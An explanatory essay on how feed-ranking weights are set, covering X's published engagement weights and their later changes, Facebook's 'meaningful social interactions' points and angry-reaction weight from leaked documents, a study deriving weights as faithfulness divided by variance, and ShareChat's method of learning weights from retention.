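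Narayanan was glad that the 2023 formula left out viewing time, but the formula now includes it. Its weight looks negligible, but it applies to a predicted number of seconds rather than a probability. If the formula uses raw seconds, a predicted 30 seconds adds 0.12, as much as a 24% chance of a like. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X may rescale the prediction first, which would make this comparison wrong. In October Musk announced a ranking model that better predicts viewing time and a retrieval model trained to find posts that people read to the end. X has not disclosed how much influence either has, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*. Better predictions could give viewing time more influence even at the same weight, because they usually vary more from one post to the next.

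### Why one report does not cancel 468 likes

Many people divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Malk wrote in *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm*, on the day of the release, that "one report can destroy your entire post." Social Media Today likewise described the weights as points "per action".

The formula uses the probability that a particular viewer will like or report a post if X shows it to her, not the number of likes or reports the post has already received. If the model predicts a 0.01% chance that she will report it, that contributes 0.0001 × −234 = −0.0234 to the score, which a 4.68% chance of a like would cancel (0.0468 × 0.5 = 0.0234). The formula does not subtract 234 when somebody else reports the post. That report could still matter in other ways, such as through a moderation decision or the data X uses to train the next model, so the weights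 don't show that organised mass reporting is harmless.

The 468 can be read as a ratio between probabilities, so a 1 in 468 chance of a report cancels a certain like. It is also a break-even point across many viewers. Suppose X considers a post for 20,000 people, and the model predicts an average 2.34% chance of a like and a 0.005% chance of a report. Those predictions add up to 468 likes and one report, so the two terms cancel on average. X still scores the post separately for each viewer, so it may rank well for most of them and low only for the few with a high predicted chance of reporting it.

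According to *X published the real rules of reach*, X's engineers wrote in a comment above the weights that the numbers reflect both how much X values an action and how often it happens. The weights therefore don't show that X considers a report 468 times as bad as a like is good. Similarly, a copied link has a high weight, 20, partly because hardly anyone copies links. This is odd if the score is supposed to be the expected value of showing a post, because the low probability of a rare action already accounts for its rarity. It makes more sense if the aim is for rare actions to have a noticeable effect on the order. Each weight combines a judgement about value with an adjustment for frequency, and X has not published the two parts separately.

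### What happens after the sum

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes five steps X uses to change the scores before anyone sees the feed. These changes also determine which goals take priority when they conflict.

The first applies to posts whose negative terms outweigh the positive ones. X squeezes their scores into a narrow band just above zero, below every other post's score and in the same order as before. This doesn't change the ranking by itself, but later steps multiply the scores. Without the band, a discount that multiplies a score of −0.040 by 0.75 would raise it to −0.030, moving a bad post up.

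The second step can lift one little-seen post from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around 15th or 16th place. X accepts a lower predicted score in that position to give a new author a chance and to learn how people react to the post.

Third, X discounts repeated posts by the same author. The first keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%. These figures fit the formula 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ, where n is the number of posts by that author already counted, so the multiplier never falls below 0.25. An author's second post needs 1.6 times the score of another author's first post to rank equally with it.

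Fourth, X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75. It applies the same discount to replies and reposts from accounts she follows. A post from an account she doesn't follow therefore needs a third more predicted engagement to score as high as an original post from one she follows.

These two discounts are enough to reverse most of a short feed:

| Post | Weighted sum | Multiplier | Adjusted score |
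|---|---|---|---|
| First post by a followed author | 0.200 | 1 | 0.200 |
| Second post by the same author | 0.150 | 0.625 | 0.094 |
| Post by a stranger | 0.130 | 0.75 | 0.098 |
| Post by another followed author | 0.100 | 1 | 0.100 |

The weighted sum ranked the last post third, but it finishes second. The other two posts also swap order. The sums are illustrative, but gaps of this size between neighbouring posts would not be surprising.

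In the fifth step, X chooses a set of posts using a determinantal point process, a method that favours high-scoring posts that differ from one another. In the standard version, the combined value of two posts with similarity s is multiplied by 1 − s². That factor is 0.91 when the similarity is 0.3 and 0.19 when it is 0.9, so a near-duplicate adds little however well it scores. X applies this method to roughly the top 150 posts. A setting between 0 and 1, currently 0.65, determines how much scores count relative to variety. X then sorts the chosen posts by score again. This partly solves the problem of showing someone a tenth joke in a row.

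If the viewer and the author follow each other, the reply weight on the author's original posts rises from 5 to 20. A 4% chance of a reply then adds 0.8 to the score instead of 0.2, while a post the viewer probably won't answer gains almost nothing. In 2023 Twitter had a more commercial adjustment, which multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between two and four. Narayanan cautioned that this did not mean two to four times the audience, because the effect of a higher score depends on the competing posts and on how users respond. The same caution applies to the 0.75.

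### Changes since August

The August figures are already out of date. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* compares the releases up to early December 2026, though it is one user's reading, made with the help of an AI model. The weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in December. Mick also gives weights of 0.708 for a like and 0.274 for a click, and lists the weights for a copied link, a mute, a block and a report as unchanged.

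Mick summarises this as a larger penalty for "not interested". The penalty has grown relative to the weight on a copied link, from 2.2 times to 2.8 times, but it has shrunk relative to the weight on a like, from 86.4 times in August to 78.7 times now, because the like weight rose faster. The rise in the like weight also reduced the ratio of a report to a like from the notorious 468 to about 331, though the weight on a report hasn't changed.

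The first two increases in the penalty were exactly 10% each, and the latest was 5%. These round numbers suggest that engineers adjusted the weight by hand and watched the results, rather than recalculating it from data each time. This is a guess, because X has not explained the changes.

### What the files leave out

Anyone can now check whether X penalises links or posts from strangers. It gives a small positive weight to the predicted opening of a link and lowers the scores of strangers' posts by a quarter. X mostly does not explain why it chose these numbers. The comment about value and frequency states a principle but gives no calculation, and the release does not establish which higher-level goal the weights serve, so a reader cannot tell whether that goal is time spent. Musk's October announcement included a chart of the seconds users spend on X each day, which he said were reaching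 new highs. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* notes that nobody has independently verified those figures.

None of the listed terms measures wellbeing or predicts an answer to a survey. The negative terms come closest, since they record that someone did not want a post. The code reserves the 12th place in the feed for an occasional survey, so X can ask people about their feeds, but under the published weights their answers do not directly affect the score.

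Twitter also withheld its training data and "model weights", according to a 2023 statement quoted in *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm*. Model weights are the millions of learned numbers inside the prediction model, not the ten weights in the table. Without them, nobody outside Twitter could work out why a particular post had reached a particular person. Musk had presented the 2023 release as a way to expose any "shadow banning", the quiet demotion of people's posts, as Robison (2023) reported in *Fortune*. But Twitter also left out most of the code for training the classifiers that decide which posts to demote.

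X released much more in August 2026. Keith Coleman, its vice president of product, told TechCrunch, in remarks quoted on Slashdot, that people can run the ranker themselves. But the live model's learned numbers and training data remain private, and they matter more now that the model has replaced most of the hand-written rules. A researcher's comment published in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026) argues that Musk no longer needs programmers to write a political slant into the code, because the model can learn from past behaviour that anger holds attention. The comment describes how such a model could work and does not measure X's feed. The published weights could not refute it, because a like has the same weight whether the model predicts it for a bicycle guide or an insult.

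In July, Musk promised that outside reviewers would check whether the live feed runs on the published code, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). X let some outside researchers see the code before the August release, Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. Reading the code in advance is useful, but it is a weaker check than the one Musk described.

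### What European law asks for

Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, requires platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, in plain language. Platforms must name the criteria that matter most in deciding what users see and give the reasons for their relative importance. They must also describe any options users have to change these parameters. Where there are several ranking options, users must be able to switch between them easily from the feed itself.

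A platform could comply with Article 27 without publishing numerical weights, by explaining that it ranks mainly by the chance of a reply or a share and why it favours those over likes. X's file is far more precise, but it is a list of numbers on a site for programmers and doesn't include the reasons for them. The file also doesn't show whether X's terms and conditions give those reasons. For a user, "we count a copied link heavily because few people bother to copy one" would be more informative than "20", though a researcher who wants to test that explanation needs the number as well.

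Narayanan has more hope for the Act's audit requirements. He thinks a feed's effects depend on how users and the algorithm respond to each other, which takes experiments and data to study. He still considers it essential for platforms to disclose how they define engagement, which he says they could do without releasing any code.

### Does publication help people game the feed?

Kumari reports that X withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks the rules. X's stated reason was that spammers could learn to evade them if they were published.

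The published weights changed the advice people gave. Within days, *X published the real rules of reach* told readers that making posts people forward is "the whole game", and Social Media Today recommended optimising for re-sharing. By December X had built labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. According to Mick, X says that predicted replies no longer count towards a post's place in the feed if it has the reply label. He could not confirm that the rule is active, because one switch is not in the public code. The timing fits the worry about gaming, but people were begging for likes and replies long before August 2026, so X might well have needed the labels anyway.

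Weights on predictions are also harder to exploit than weights on counts. If 50 friends copy a post's link, the post's score rises only if the copies lead the model to expect other viewers to copy it too. The copies do not themselves add 50 × 20 points. A spammer with a copy of a rule-violation classifier, however, could test different wordings until a banned post got through. The case for secrecy is therefore much stronger for those classifiers than for the weights. Narayanan argues that even where gaming is a risk, platforms can detect it and make their ranking more resistant.

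## Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" and the angry reaction

Facebook has not published its weights as X has, but leaked documents show some of them and how staff chose them, which X mostly did not explain. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed the documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2021, and journalists obtained the redacted copies that her lawyers gave to Congress. The documents cover a 2018 change to the feed that Facebook said would make people better off, the harm that its own staff traced to the change, and several occasions when executives had to choose between fewer harmful posts and more activity.

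### A new goal for the feed

Facebook announced the change on 11 January 2018. Mosseri (2018), in *Bringing People Closer Together*, explained that the feed would predict which posts a user might want to discuss with friends and show those higher up. Posts from friends and family would take priority over videos and articles from publishers. (Adam Mosseri ran the News Feed at the time.)

Mark Zuckerberg gave wellbeing as the reason for the change, citing research suggesting that passively watching and reading was worse for people than interacting with others. He wrote that he expected time on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall. On 31 January, Fortune (2018) reported that changes to the feed had cut time spent by roughly 5%, but this was less than three weeks after the announcement, too early to give much evidence about the long run.

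Facebook also had a less publicised reason for the change. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report from internal memos that likes, comments and reshares had declined through 2017. People had been writing fewer original posts for years, and staff feared they might eventually stop using Facebook altogether. The teams that studied the decline never worked out the cause, but they suspected that professional video was part of it. If so, the same change could serve both users' wellbeing and Facebook's interest in keeping them. An employee linked the two in a training video: "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

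### How staff chose the points

Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes an internal note of 21 December 2017 that gives the MSI points for the first half of 2018.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or a reshare with no added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

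"Significant" meant at least five different words or, for reshares and messages, a photo or video. (Hagey and Horwitz put an event reply at 30 points instead of 15.) Facebook could then multiply the points by a number based on how close the two people were: 0.5 if they were only members of the same group, 0.3 if they were strangers. A significant comment from a stranger was therefore worth 9 points, regardless of its content.

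Unlike X's weights, which multiply predictions, these points counted interactions that had already happened. Facebook used the total to measure success and arranged the feed to maximize it. If the points were wrong, a launch test that measured MSI could not reveal the mistake, because it would use the same points.

Staff had little more than a month to choose the numbers. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, and learned that who the other person was mattered more than the kind of interaction. This helped them set the multipliers for closeness. They also used the results of experiments in which some posts got a few extra likes or comments to predict how many more original posts each kind of feedback would lead the recipient to write.

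The second method values a comment by how much it encourages its recipient to post again. Facebook was short of posts, but the number of posts doesn't measure how much better off people are. The final points also didn't always follow the survey. Many people cared little about having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends. A reshare with a few words added still got 30 points, the same as a comment.

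Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society told Metz that the note did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. I think this kind of gap matters most here, because someone can value her friends' comments in general without valuing a quarrel with one of them. A Facebook spokeswoman replied that a "significant amount" of research went into MSI, that the company had run three tests of it before launch, and that it was not a "sea change", because likes, comments and shares had already counted in the ranking.

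### What it did to usage and wellbeing

Facebook's tests in August 2018 showed that the change had slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted. But a November 2019 staff note quoted by Metz lists time spent looking at the feed among the things that rose during 2018. The two accounts may draw on different tests.

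The ranking change did less for its stated goal. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2018 Facebook survey of 100,000 people that found no difference in general wellbeing between users with the new ranking and a holdout group that had kept the old one for six months. If half of the people surveyed were in the holdout, a survey of that size would usually detect a difference of 0.02 standard deviations, so any direct effect on the average user was probably tiny. In another 2018 holdout test, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%.

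Like other experiments on individual viewers, these comparisons miss any harm from publishers writing nastier posts to suit the new formula, because people in the holdout saw those posts too.

Facebook kept adjusting the new goal to protect usage. In April 2018 staff found that MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India. By the end of September they had identified 11 countries where the feed would mix MSI with more video, which the change was meant to reduce. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that MSI was no longer an effective way to increase sessions, the number of times people open Facebook.

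### Why the formula rewarded arguments

A comment earned a post the same points whether it was friendly or furious. Suppose the bicycle guide and a post insulting cyclists reach the same group of friends (the counts are illustrative, and the multipliers for closeness are left out).

| Post | Likes | Emoji reactions | Long comments | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle guide | 60 | 4 "love" | 3 | 60 + 20 + 90 = 170 |
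| Insult to cyclists | 20 | 30 "angry" | 12 | 20 + 150 + 360 = 530 |

The insult gets a third as many likes but three times as many points, so a system that ranks posts by predicted points will show more posts like it.

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure "to make bad content or underperform". His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" say, which had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. That November a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and saw the same pattern across 13 other popular publishers and sites.

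Political parties reported similar effects to Facebook's researchers. According to an internal report of April 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had moved its posts from 50% to 80% negative. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks got the most engagement.

Peretti had a commercial interest, since Hagey and Horwitz report that BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018. Political parties may also be glad to blame Facebook for their own attacks. Still, parties in several countries and a large publisher described the same incentive, and the research on comments and clicks fits what they said. The size of the effect is much less clear. One security firm counted 43% more insults and threats on Spanish political pages over 15 months, but those months followed the clashes over Catalan independence. About 14 months after the change,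 Nieman Lab reported data from the tracking company NewsWhip showing that divisive topics did well and the angry reaction dominated many pages, but it acknowledged that such posts might have risen anyway. Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions and that some of them had been growing for decades.

Another feature of the formula, called "downstream MSI", made things worse. It raised a post's score if Facebook expected people further along a chain of reshares to comment on it or share it. A user could therefore see a post partly because Facebook expected strangers to comment on it or share it later. Facebook's researchers found misinformation, toxicity and violent content to be "inordinately prevalent among reshares".

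Scores also had no upper limit. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, report that an average post scored a few hundred but that some scored as much as a billion. Facebook demoted some harmful posts by halving their scores, but a post cut from a billion to half a billion still had enough points to rank first.

### From five likes to none

In 2017, Facebook began giving each emoji reaction five times the weight of a like, about a year after introducing the reactions. It reasoned that choosing an emoji takes an extra step and so signals a stronger response. Merrill and Oremus add that Facebook often gave high weights to new features it wanted people to adopt. Facebook later changed the weights.

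| Date | Angry | Love and sad |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, first cut | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

Users who pressed the angry button might have shared the author's anger or been angry at the post. Zuckerberg once publicly encouraged people to use the button to show dislike, although the formula would then show them more posts like the ones they disliked.

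In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on political misinformation, toxic political posts, low-quality news and false health claims. From that July, staff proposed cutting the weight of several reactions. A later version would have kept "love" and "sad" worth four likes each because they were safer, but at the last minute Facebook dropped the plan to apply such changes worldwide. One employee said afterwards that the company had chosen caution "by not trying to distinguish different reaction types". Others defended anger itself, saying it might be essential to protests against corrupt governments.

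The Cato Institute objects that critics overstated the importance of the angry weight, because people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often. The weekly totals are consistent with that ratio: 429 million angry reactions, 11 billion "loves" and 63 billion likes. At five points each, the angry reactions come to 2.1 billion points and the "loves" to 55 billion. But a feed ranks individual posts, and angry reactions were concentrated on certain posts. In the example above, they account for 150 of the insult's 530 points and none of the guide's.

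Further research found that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts, whether from friends or strangers, and in 2020 Facebook finally cut the weight. By July staff were choosing between 0 and 0.5. A document quoted by Metz says that they consulted the communications team to see whether one was "more externally defendable", and settled on 0. (The next section describes a Facebook study that uses the old reaction weights as a baseline.)

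After the cut, the company's data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, while their activity was unaffected. Merrill and Oremus conclude that there had been no trade-off. They don't report how large these effects were, and Facebook changed other weights at about the same time. For example, it stopped counting single-character comments, which had been worth 15 likes each. Still, the results give no evidence that three years of rewarding anger had increased activity much.

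Facebook's vice president of engineering, Lars Backstrom, replied that people will exploit any optimisation in some way, and that the company has an integrity team to find and limit the damage.

### Political posts lose their predicted comments and shares

In spring 2020, Facebook reduced the role of downstream MSI for posts about politics and health, after early tests showed that this limited false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such problems, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other posts. In an April 2020 memo, she reported his answer as "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

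In effect, this set a minimum for MSI. The memo is Stepanov's account of the meeting, not a transcript, and she also wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea. An undated Facebook experiment plan proposes removing the downstream term from all content because the company's classifier missed much of the political content in countries at high risk of violence. The plan lists MSI and sessions among the measures for judging the result.

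In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that put "less emphasis" on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. According to an internal description that Cunningham and colleagues quote, those two predictions no longer raised the ranking of political posts at all. Backstrom said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the disadvantages of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits. User surveys had prompted the wider effort to show less politics, which also followed criticism over the attack on the US Capitol that January.

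Facebook probably gave up less with this change than it would have with a general one. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that the company claimed in November 2020 that political news made up only 6% of what an average American user saw. But removing the reward for outrage doesn't ensure that something better replaces it, and the change may have harmed users. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) describes worries that such policies leave people more open to misinformation, because exposure to news increases knowledge and reduces false beliefs.

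### "Good for the world" or "bad for the world"

The clearest record of a choice between two goals comes from a series of 2020 experiments called "P(Bad for the World)". *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes the experiments, drawing on an internal summary.

Facebook asked users whether particular posts they had seen were good or bad for the world. Users were more likely to answer "bad" for posts that reached many people. The team trained a model on the answers to predict how users would judge other posts, and ranked posts lower when the predicted answer was "bad".

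The first version demoted these posts strongly. Users saw less objectionable content, but they also opened Facebook less often. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," the team wrote. Facebook approved a second version, which demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. It left more of the objectionable content in the feed than the first version had, but it did not reduce sessions or time spent.

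Cunningham's model of trade-offs suggests why a gentle demotion might reduce engagement so little. A small penalty only swaps posts whose scores were already close, so each swap loses little engagement. When benefit and engagement are uncorrelated, raising the weight on benefit from 0 to 0.1 achieves 10% of the greatest possible benefit and loses 0.5% of engagement, while equal weights lose 29%. The weaker version may still have reduced sessions by an amount too small for the experiment to detect.

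Roose and colleagues give no figures for either version, so nobody outside the company can say how many sessions Facebook would have lost or how many bad posts it kept. But the order of events shows that Facebook chose between the two designs based on their effect on sessions. Facebook's spokesman Joe Osborne said that the company never changes the feed solely for the effect on time spent, and that the reporters' sources had no authority over decisions. His first point is compatible with the summary, which concerns sessions rather than time spent and describes a design that did reduce harm.

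Former employees have claimed that Facebook chose this survey question because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation, according to Cunningham and colleagues. If so, the survey was partly a way to justify demotions the company already wanted. The question also asked whether a post was good for the world, so the answers don't measure whether it was good for the person who saw it.

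Soon after the US election that November, Facebook also temporarily raised the weight on a quality score for news publishers. CNN and National Public Radio became more visible, and highly partisan pages on both sides became less visible. Some employees wanted to keep what they called the "nicer news feed". Guy Rosen, who oversaw the integrity teams, said Facebook had never planned to make the change permanent.

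### Internal figures in a lawsuit

Massachusetts quoted other internal documents in a 2023 lawsuit against Meta, Facebook's parent company. One concerns a setting that hides the number of likes on a post. When the setting was off by default, 0.72% of users turned it on, while 35% left it on when it was on by default. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an Instagram study in which hiding likes reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but had no effect on general wellbeing.

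These are Meta's own measurements, though the state chose which ones to quote. They do not prove the state's allegation that Meta broke the law, but they do show Meta knew that the same option reached almost fifty times as many people when it was on by default.

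## Calculating the weights: a Facebook study and ShareChat's method

Facebook's staff set the points for a comment or a reshare in just over a month, and X's engineers seem to adjust some of their weights in round steps of 5% or 10%. Others have tried to calculate the weights. Smitha Milli, Emma Pierson and Nikhil Garg derived a formula for the weights that serve the user best and tested it on Facebook data. Engineers at ShareChat, an Indian social media company, had a system learn its weights from live traffic. Both methods require someone to specify first what the weights should achieve.

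### Faithfulness divided by variance

The model of Milli, Pierson and Garg has only two posts, one that the user values and one that she doesn't. They could be the bicycle guide and the celebrity teaser. The feed cannot observe value, so it relies on predictions of behaviours such as likes, and each prediction has four parts:

Prediction = value + bias + producer's effort + noise

Bias is the part of a behaviour that is unrelated to value, such as the extra clicks that a teasing headline attracts. Effort is whatever the producer does to increase the behaviour, such as begging for likes, and we assume for now that producers make none. Noise is estimation error. The prediction would have been slightly different if the platform had trained its model on a different sample of users, and the variance measures how much predictions differ between samples.

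Value-faithfulness is how well a behaviour separates items the user values on reflection from items she does not. In the model, it is the average prediction for the valued post minus the average prediction for the post she does not value, before any effort. A platform could estimate it by asking users which posts were worth their time. If users like 25% of those posts and 5% of the rest, a like has a value-faithfulness of 0.2.

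The feed ranks the two posts by their weighted sums. The best weights are the ones that most often put the guide on top, and they follow in four steps:

1. The guide's average lead over the teaser is the sum of weight × faithfulness over all behaviours.
2. The variance of that lead is twice the sum of weight² × variance. (It is twice because both posts have noisy predictions, and the model assumes that errors in different behaviours are unrelated.)
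3. With normally distributed noise, the chance of the right order depends only on the average lead divided by its standard deviation.
4. A slightly higher weight on a behaviour adds to the lead in proportion to its faithfulness, and adds to the variance in proportion to its current weight × its variance. If one behaviour gave more extra lead per unit of extra variance than another, the designer could shift weight towards it and do better. At the best weights no such shift is left, so faithfulness / (weight × variance) is the same for every behaviour.

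Rearranged, the last line is the formula: each weight should be proportional to faithfulness divided by variance.

Suppose a like has a faithfulness of 0.2 and a variance of 0.01, while the predicted answer to a survey question has a faithfulness of 0.6 and a variance of 0.06. The formula gives 0.2 / 0.01 = 20 for the like and 0.6 / 0.06 = 10 for the survey prediction, or two thirds and one third when the weights are scaled to sum to 1. The survey prediction is three times as faithful as the like but gets half as much weight because its variance is six times as high.

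| Weight on like, survey | Average lead | Standard deviation of lead | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 7.9% |
| 0, 1 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 4.2% |
| 1/4, 3/4 (faithfulness alone) | 0.50 | 0.26 | 2.8% |
| 1/2, 1/2 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 1.6% |
| 2/3, 1/3 (the formula) | 0.33 | 0.15 | 1.3% |

The survey is still the better signal. Used alone, it produces about half as many mistakes as the like, and even with its smaller weight it accounts for 0.20 of the 0.33 lead. It gets less weight because its errors are large, and multiplying a noisy number also multiplies its noise. Predicted survey answers tend to be noisy in practice. At the workshop written up by Cunningham and colleagues, one platform reported that such predictions typically have a correlation of only about 0.2 with people's actual answers.

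The weights therefore depend on how much data the platform has. If it collected enough answers to cut the survey's variance from 0.06 to 0.02, the survey's weight would rise to 0.6 and wrong orders would fall below 0.1%, even though users' opinions of the posts hadn't changed. The best weights would also change, to about 0.57 and 0.43, if the errors in the two original predictions had a correlation of 0.5.

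The formula may help explain X's table, where a copied link has 40 times the weight of a like, partly because people copy links so rarely. Suppose 5.5% of viewers like a post they value and 5% like one they don't, while 0.03% and 0.01%, respectively, copy the link. When a platform estimates a small rate by counting, the variance of the estimate is roughly proportional to the rate. The gap for likes is about a tenth of the average rate, while the gap for copies is as large as the average rate, so the formula gives a copy about ten times the weight of a like. On this reading, an action's weight measures how strongly it indicates that the user values the post, and the action need not be worth anything in itself. X has not said that it reasons this way, and its prediction model pools data across posts, so the noise may behave differently.

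The model covers only two posts, far fewer than a feed. In simulations with many items, the formula came close to the best weights when all valued items attracted similar behaviour, but fell clearly short of them when some valued items attracted much more of it than others. The model also implies a weaker rule, that a behaviour both less faithful and noisier than another should get the lower weight. Given the simulation results, this rule is more trustworthy than the formula's precise numbers. A team can often apply it without very exact measurements, and it reduces the number of weight combinations to test on live users.

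### What happens when producers game the weights

Creators respond to weights. According to YouTube's *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, some creators deliberately made longer videos after YouTube began to rank by watch time as well as clicks in 2012. YouTube warned them that a sketch that drags on can lose its viewers.

In the model, each producer can put effort into raising any of the predictions, and each further increase is harder than the last. A behaviour's strategy-robustness is how hard it is to inflate. Surprisingly, gaming doesn't change which weights are best for the user. The two producers want first place equally and find effort equally hard, so they put in the same amount. Both scores rise by the same number and the order stays the same.

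The producers are worse off, because their extra effort gained them nothing. The best weights for them therefore favour behaviours that are hard to fake. If a survey answer takes nine times as much effort to inflate as a like, swapping the weights in the example (to one third on the like and two thirds on the survey) cuts the wasted effort by nearly 60%. It also makes the ranking worse for the user, raising the share of wrong orders from 1.3% to 2.4%. Producers have less reason to game the ranking when predictions are very noisy, because the result is mostly chance, or very precise, because the worse post can't catch up.

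The result for users assumes that both producers find it equally easy to raise their scores, which is unlikely when one is a spam operation and the other is a cycling club. Suppose the teaser's producer can add 0.15 to its predicted likes without effort and the cyclist can't. The cyclist's lead in predicted likes shrinks from 0.2 to 0.05, and the old weights now get the order wrong 5.9% of the time. The best weights become one third on the like and two thirds on the survey, which reduces mistakes to 3.9%. Strategy-robustness therefore matters for users too when a designer expects one-sided gaming.

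In the model, effort also changes only the predictions, not the post. Milli, Pierson and Garg acknowledge that their result would fail if effort made content better. It would presumably also fail if effort made content worse, and Polish and Spanish parties told Facebook that this had happened to their posts.

### Testing the formula on 70 million links

Facebook gave researchers a dataset of about 70 million web links, each shared publicly at least 100 times between 2017 and 2022. It includes view and reaction counts for each link, split by viewers' age, gender and political leaning. Facebook added random noise to protect privacy, so a link can appear to have more likes than views, or a negative number of "loves". The researchers used a regression method designed for this kind of noise to estimate the share of viewers who gave each reaction.

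They then ranked links from 2017 as if for a feed that shows everyone the same thing, using only links with at least 100,000 views in the month, which account for 90% of all link views. They calculated weights from one month's data, used them to rank the next month's links, and repeated this through the year. To measure noise, they drew a sample of 1,000 links, resampled it 100 times and recorded how much the estimated reaction rates varied.

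The comparison covered three sets of weights on Facebook's six reactions.

| Weights | How they were set | Largest weights |
|---|---|---|
| User-optimal | Faithfulness divided by variance | "Love" and "wow" |
| Faithfulness only | Faithfulness, ignoring noise | "Love" and like |
| Facebook's 2017 weights | 5 for each emoji, 1 for a like | All five emoji equally |

The user-optimal weights produced the most total value. They also put less misinformation at the top than either alternative, according to Facebook's outside fact-checkers. The links they put there came from better websites, according to expert ratings of news domains.

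The researchers had no survey answers to measure value, so they assumed that a "love" was worth 1 and that any other reaction was worth its correlation with "love". A link's value was the sum of its reactions, each multiplied by that number. This definition guarantees that the faithfulness-only weights would have won if there had been no noise. The test shows that allowing for noise helps to recover this total, but there are good reasons to doubt that the total has much to do with what people value. Hardly anyone would "love" an article about contaminated drinking water, for example, even though it might be the most useful thing a person reads all week.

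The correlations also use counts rather than shares of viewers, and widely seen links collect more of everything. Here are four invented articles:

| Views | "Love" | "Angry" |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 200 |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Within each pair, the article that people love more makes fewer of them angry. The two reactions have a correlation of −1 when measured as shares of viewers but +0.57 when measured as counts, which would make each "angry" count as more than half a "love". Restricting the data to popular links reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

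The study also has smaller problems. The weights came from the previous month, but the reaction rates they multiplied came from the same month as the measurements of value, so ranking links well would have been harder in a live system. The formula penalises variance, some of which is noise added for privacy, and that noise was more than twice as large for likes as for emoji. This is probably part of why the formula moved weight from likes to "wows". Facebook's own engineers have the true counts, so they might have got different weights from the same formula. Re-ranking old links also cannot show how publishers would have responded.

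The results for misinformation and website quality are stronger evidence, since neither measure uses the "love" reaction and the formula was not optimized for either. They also fit what Facebook found when it stopped rewarding anger. The researchers recommend using a survey in place of "love", which would be the obvious improvement.

### Learning weights from retention at ShareChat

A company can avoid defining the value of a post if it picks a long-term outcome, such as whether users keep coming back, and looks for the weights that raise it. Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms often want to do this but have no agreed method. Experiments need many users for a long time, so a platform can test only a small fraction of the possible combinations. Ten weights with three settings each make 59,049 combinations. Past data is plentiful and gives precise estimates, but these may be biased.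 For example, people who write long comments come back more often, but this may be because they already liked the platform.

The workshop participants did agree that the weights which maximise retention tend to be higher for actions that take time, effort or intent, such as reading for longer, adding a comment to a repost, bookmarking a post or following its author.

ShareChat's method, which Jeunen and colleagues published in 2024, learns which weights to use, whereas a normal recommender learns which posts to show from users' clicks. The system chooses a set of weights, uses them in the value model to rank posts, and learns from the effect on a long-term target, such as retention or growth, which the company calls its North Star.

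To get this data, the platform has to vary the weights randomly around their usual values and record which weights each user got and what happened next. Randomizing removes the problem of the keen commenters, because keen and indifferent users are equally likely to get any given weights.

The standard way to judge a new rule from such records is to reweight them. If the platform gave 10% of users a high like weight and the new rule would give it to 40%, each of those users counts four times. This lets engineers compare many rules without running a new experiment for each. Jeunen and colleagues had to extend existing methods to handle several weights at once, each a continuous number.

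The danger is that a search through many candidates finds the luckiest one. Suppose 100 sets of weights are all equally good, and each estimate has a standard error of one percentage point. The best-looking set will then appear about 2.5 points better than it is. ShareChat's system guards against this by maximising a pessimistic lower bound instead of the estimate. With made-up numbers:

| Weights | Users who tried them | Share who came back | 95% lower bound |
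|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 10,000 | 61% | 60.2% |
| Set 2 | 100 | 66% | 58.2% |

The second set looks better by five points, but the cautious rule picks the first.

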